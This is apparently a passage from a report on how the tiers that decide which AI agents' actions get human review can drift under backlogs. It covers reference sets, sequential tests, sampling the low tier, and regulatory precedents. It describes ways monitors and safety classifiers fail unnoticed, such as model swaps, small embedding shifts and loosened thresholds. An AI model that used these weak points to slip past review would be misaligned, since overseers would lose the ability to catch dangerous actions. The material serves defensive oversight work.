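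The date of an edit does not show why it was made. In objecting to a proposed New York banking rule, the law firm Nixon Peabody (2016) argued that every monitoring system needs repeated adjustment to reduce false alerts, which distract from the true ones. People are most likely to notice false alerts when the queue is long, so honest tuning may also cluster then. The reason recorded at the time helps to distinguish honest tuning from edits meant to shorten the queue, as does any test of the cases that the edit removed from review.

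A tier boundary can shift without anyone editing the rules. Zhang and Yang kept the instructions and the threshold the same and replaced each of three scoring models with a newer version from the same family. Between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. A company that reviewed the riskiest 30% of cases would still review the same number after such an update, but many of the cases would be different. Part of the turnover is random, since a model's scores vary a little from one run to the next, and Zhang and Yang studied research proposals, not agents' actions. Still, a company should log a new model version as it would a rule edit.

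*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) reports that safety classifiers working from another model's internal representation of a text (its embedding) can fail sharply when that representation changes by only 1% to 2%, and that their confidence scores are then of little use. The experiment used artificial changes. The paper recommends retraining such a classifier whenever the underlying model changes and checking it against labelled cases.

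To see whether a boundary has recovered, the company can train a simple model on tier decisions from before the surge, then have it predict the tiers of actions that arrive after the queue has cleared. If the model would send 10% of these actions to the top tier and the pipeline sends 6%, the boundary has not returned to its earlier position, although a better classifier installed during the surge would also produce this gap. If volume has risen permanently, the queue may never clear, and then the company cannot run the test.

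### Classifying the same cases again

A reference set avoids many of these problems because its cases never change. Each month the company has its current rules, model and people classify the same saved cases. If the answers change, the rules, the model or the people must have changed. If the company has kept the old versions, it can find out which by varying one at a time, for example by running the old rules with the new model.

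Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested this idea on a related problem. Companies often use a strong language model, called a judge, to score their AI products' answers. When the scores fall, either the product has become worse or the judge has changed. Li had the judge regularly re-score a fixed set of examples that people had already rated. Changes in the product cannot affect these scores, so any lasting change in them suggests that the judge has changed.

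The method worked better with a larger set and more frequent re-scoring. In simulations, Li replaced the judge with a newer, slightly more lenient model. With 200 examples and a re-scoring after every fifth new item, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. With 50 examples and a re-scoring after every twentieth item, it detected the change in only four of 60 runs on each. After a larger, artificial change to the judge, the smaller setup wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset. Li varied the size and frequency together, so the results do not show which matters more.

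Frequent checking creates false alarms. Li found that running a new significance test after every observation, a common practice, raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. Monthly checks create fewer, but twelve separate tests at the 5% level still give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

Li uses a test that stays valid however often someone looks at it. It works like a series of bets that something has changed. In a version adapted to tiers, the reference set contains cases that originally went to the top tier, and the company starts with an imaginary $1. After it classifies a randomly chosen case again, it multiplies the money by

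1 + λ(x − q)

where x is 1 if the case now goes to the low tier and 0 if it does not, q is the share that went to the low tier at the start, and λ is the size of the bet. If nothing has changed, this factor averages exactly 1, and the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. The company therefore raises an alarm at $20. Suppose q is 2%, because the model sometimes gives a different answer when asked again, and λ is 5. Each case that goes down multiplies the money by 5.9, and each one that stays up multiplies it by 0.9. If the model starts sending a tenth of the cases down, the money will typically reach $20 after about 40 cases.

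Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls before a company switches to a new model. If the scores have collapsed onto a few values, the company should not use the model. If the order of the cases has changed by more than the usual random variation, it should score them again. If all the scores have only moved up or down together, it can adjust the scale. The choice of cases affects the result. One new model looked considerably stricter than its predecessor on examples Zhang and Yang had selected for the check, half of which were clearly sound or clearly flawed. On ordinary proposals, the difference was about a third as large and could have been chance.

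People are harder to test than models. They may remember the reference cases, and if they classify them on a quiet afternoon, the results will not show how they classify cases with 300 actions waiting. The company should mix the reference cases into the live queue without marking them, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms.

People's standards also change for reasons unrelated to a queue. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined votes in which people compared answers from two AI models and could rate both as bad. For 18 models that had not changed, the share of votes rating both answers as bad rose by an average of 1.4 percentage points a month. After the study subtracted the trend on other unchanged models, only 0.19 points a month remained. Most of the rise therefore came from voters becoming harder to please. If reviewers also become stricter, that could hide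 the fact that the company has loosened a threshold.

A reference set also goes out of date. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can start to disagree with people more often because the cases it receives have changed. If agents start using a new tool, last year's reference cases will still get the same answers, so they won't show how well the judge handles cases involving that tool. The company needs to add new cases, but it should track them separately so that it can still compare results on the old ones over time.

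### Checking a sample of the low tier

Below-threshold testing checks a random sample of low-tier actions to estimate how many should have received a full review, but finding rare errors takes a large sample. If 0.1% of low-tier actions belong in a higher tier, 3,000 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Detecting a rise takes many more. To tell a rate of p₁ in one period from a rate of p₂ in the next, the number of checks needed in each period is

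n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. Distinguishing a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% takes about 23,500 checks per period. At ten minutes each, that is roughly 3,900 hours, or two years' work for one person.

Sampling only the cases closest to the boundary requires fewer checks, because errors are more common there. Telling a 2% error rate from a 4% one takes about 1,140 checks per period, but U.S. Bank learned a great deal from 47 because more than a third of them led to a report. However, a sample near the boundary misses errors far below it. The sample also changes when the threshold moves, since the cases just below a looser cut-off are riskier than those just below the old one. The company should therefore also check a small random sample of the whole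 low tier.

In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) try to monitor a safety classifier's errors without having people check cases. They note that the number of items the classifier blocks does not reveal the harmful ones it misses, because a missed item looks like any other that passed. Instead, they trained a small program on the classifier's internal state to estimate the chance that each verdict breaks the company's written policy, and they raise an alarm when high estimates become more common.

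One study tested a monitor by adding content from ten harm categories that the classifier had not seen in training, raising its share steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new content made up 11.5% of the traffic. About 420 such items would have arrived by then, though not all of them were harmful. The method needs access to the classifier's internals, which a company renting a model from a vendor may not have. The correct answers also came from another language model's reading of the policy, so a mistake it shared with the classifier could go unnoticed.

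*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a test that raises an alarm when a model's average error since deployment exceeds its starting level by a set tolerance. Earlier good months can hide a recent rise in errors in this average. If the error rate is 0.1% for ten months and 0.3% for the next two, the average is only 0.13%. A company worried about a surge should also look at the most recent weeks separately.

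### Earlier warning than incident counts

Watching for an increase in incidents, which is how many companies judge a looser tier, is a slow way to detect drift. In a hypothetical pipeline, 100,000 actions go to the low tier each month, of which 100 belong higher, and 1,000 go to the top tier. If the boundary drifts and a tenth of the top-tier actions start going to the low tier, the number of misplaced actions doubles to about 200, which is still only 0.2% of the low tier.

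| Method | What the company needs to notice the change |
|---|---|
| Reference set of former top-tier cases | About 40 cases classified again |
| Random checks of the low tier | About 23,500 checks before the change and as many after it |
| Incident counts | About two years of data before the change and two years after it |

The last row assumes that one misplaced action in 100 causes an incident that someone traces back to the tier, so traced incidents rise from one a month to two. Counts this small vary a lot by chance, so it takes a long time to tell the two rates apart.

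A reference set gives a much earlier warning than incident counts when the rules, the model or the reviewers have changed. It cannot show how much harm follows, and it gives no warning if the danger comes from a new kind of action. The invented example does not prove that the method works in practice. Li's simulations support the method, but they concern scores for AI answers, not approvals of agents' actions.

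### What each view predicts

The three views of backlogs predict different patterns, although several signals look the same under two of them.

| Signal | Backlogs erode classification | Less review is right under load | Too much was in the top tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier against queue length, for similar cases | Lower when the queue is long | Lower when the queue is long, starting with the least risky cases | No link, apart from a single openly made change |
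| Number of cases sent to full review | Stays at capacity while volume grows | Stays near capacity while volume grows | Drops once, then grows with the number of risky cases |
| Reference set | Risky cases gradually move down | Answers change with the queue and then change back | Harmless groups move down once, and risky cases stay |
| Below-threshold testing | Finds more errors, including after the queue clears | Finds more during the surge, within a known limit | Finds very few at any time |
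| Cases just under the cut-off, or split | Increase as the wait grows | Possible with any fixed cut-off | Common, but the cases are harmless |
| Overrides | Mostly downward when the queue is long | Few, because the threshold itself moves | Mostly downward at all times |
| Fast route | Grows, and later reviews lapse | Grows, and later reviews catch up | Grows, and later reviews find nothing |
| Rule edits | Reduce review during backlogs and stay in force | Reduce review during backlogs and are reversed afterwards | Follow tests of past cases |
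| After the queue clears | The tier stays low | The tier recovers | The tier stays low |

If cases return to their earlier tier after the queue clears, the drop fits the view that less review is right under load. If the tier stays low, testing cases below the threshold can distinguish the other two explanations. Finding many cases that belonged higher means the boundary has eroded, while finding almost none means the old top tier was too large. A link between tier and queue length also counts against over-classification alone, which gives staff no reason to treat similar cases differently on busy days.

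Bunching, overrides and the size of the top tier are weaker evidence. They are easy to calculate and can help a company decide where to look, but each has an innocent explanation under at least one of the views. More than one view can be right about the same company. It may have had too many harmless cases in its top tier and then removed some dangerous ones along with them.

### Other reasons for a smaller top tier

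A company can correct for case mix by calculating the share of cases sent to the top tier for each type of action, then weighting the types by their initial proportions. Suppose that 900 routine actions and 100 database actions arrive in January, and that 2% of the routine actions and 50% of the database actions go to the top tier. The overall share is 6.8%. In June, 1,900 routine actions and 100 database actions arrive, so the overall share falls to 4.4% even though the percentage for each type hasn't changed. Weighted by January's mix, June's share is still 6.8%. The correction fails if the types are too broad, for example if the database actions have become more dangerous and should now go to the top tier more often.

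Better and looser classifiers both escalate fewer cases, but the better ones make fewer errors in both directions on cases with known answers. One new model that Zhang and Yang tested scored proposals more leniently than its predecessor, but the gap between its scores for sound and flawed proposals grew from 1.9 to 3.2 standard deviations. Another was also more lenient, but its gap shrank from 0.7 to 0.2. A company that looked only at average scores would have treated the two updates alike.

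Agents may also become safer, which can hide a decline in the classifier. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 actions are dangerous and the classifier misses 10% of them. A new version of the agent then attempts only 50 dangerous actions per 100,000, but the classifier misses 20%. Ten slip through in both periods, so the incident count stays the same even though the classifier's miss rate has doubled. Testing the classifier on a reference set of known dangerous actions would show the decline. The company might reasonably accept the higher miss rate, since no more dangerous actions get through, but it should know that it now depends on the agent attempting fewer of them.

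Several of these changes often happen at once. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that when Meta relaxed its risk threshold, it may also have been changing which automated sources could skip review, how its models behaved and which checks applied. They also note that engineers may fix a fault without recording an incident. A company could avoid much of this confusion about a new threshold's effect by first applying the threshold to a random half of eligible changes.

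### Lowering a tier openly

A company may have good reasons to lower a tier, and it can let others check the change, for example by writing its overload rule before an overload. The rule might raise the threshold by a set amount once 200 actions are waiting and restore the old one when the queue falls below 50, under a fixed ceiling like the one Wang and Rachev proposed. The report for the Australian government also advises setting limits in advance. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) describes software that links an alarm to a response chosen in advance. The software checks a few recent cases to calculate an upper limit on the current error rate. If the limit is acceptable, it makes a correction that uses few resources, and if not, it hands cases to people and may restore an earlier model. The tests used collections of images and artificial data, not approvals.

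New York's Department of Financial Services tried to stop firms from loosening review for lack of staff. Its December 2015 draft rule on monitoring for money laundering barred them from changing their systems on the grounds that they lacked "the resources to review the number of alerts". The law firm Nixon Peabody objected that compliance officers would have to certify that their firms obeyed the ban, at the risk of criminal penalties, even though such systems need constant adjustment and senior managers control the budget. The final rule, *Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications*, took effect in January 2017 without the ban. It instead requires a firm that finds part of its system in need of material improvement to document the problem and its planned remedy, and to let the regulator inspect the record.

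This duty is weaker in one respect, because a firm that cuts its alerts and sees nothing wrong with the result has no problem to document. But the New York Department of Financial Services also kept requirements that firms document their thresholds and the assumptions behind them, and that they have procedures to ensure changes are controlled, reported and audited. An AI company could adopt both requirements without accepting a ban. An outside auditor could then compare each change with the backlog on that date.

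If the lower threshold expires after, say, 90 days, whoever wants to keep the lower tier has to renew the threshold and attach the results of below-threshold testing. The support for expiry dates comes from individual cases, not from a trial. Nobody had to renew the 1980s exclusion used for Macondo. The five-year limits in Congress's oil and gas exclusions did not stop an officer from approving a pipeline in a corridor from 1994, but they made the error easy to prove. Software could block the use of an expired threshold, which is harder to overlook than a date in a rulebook. Renewal can still become routine, so the person who signs it should not be the one whose queue it shortens.

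Applicants and busy reviewers both gain when a case is put in a low tier, but someone whose workload does not depend on the tier has no such incentive. That person may instead put too many cases in the top tier, like a clerk who sends borderline claims to a busy director, because doing so adds nothing to their own work. The company should therefore measure that person's errors in both directions on the reference set. It should also let reviewers challenge a high tier, as long as the log records who made the final decision.
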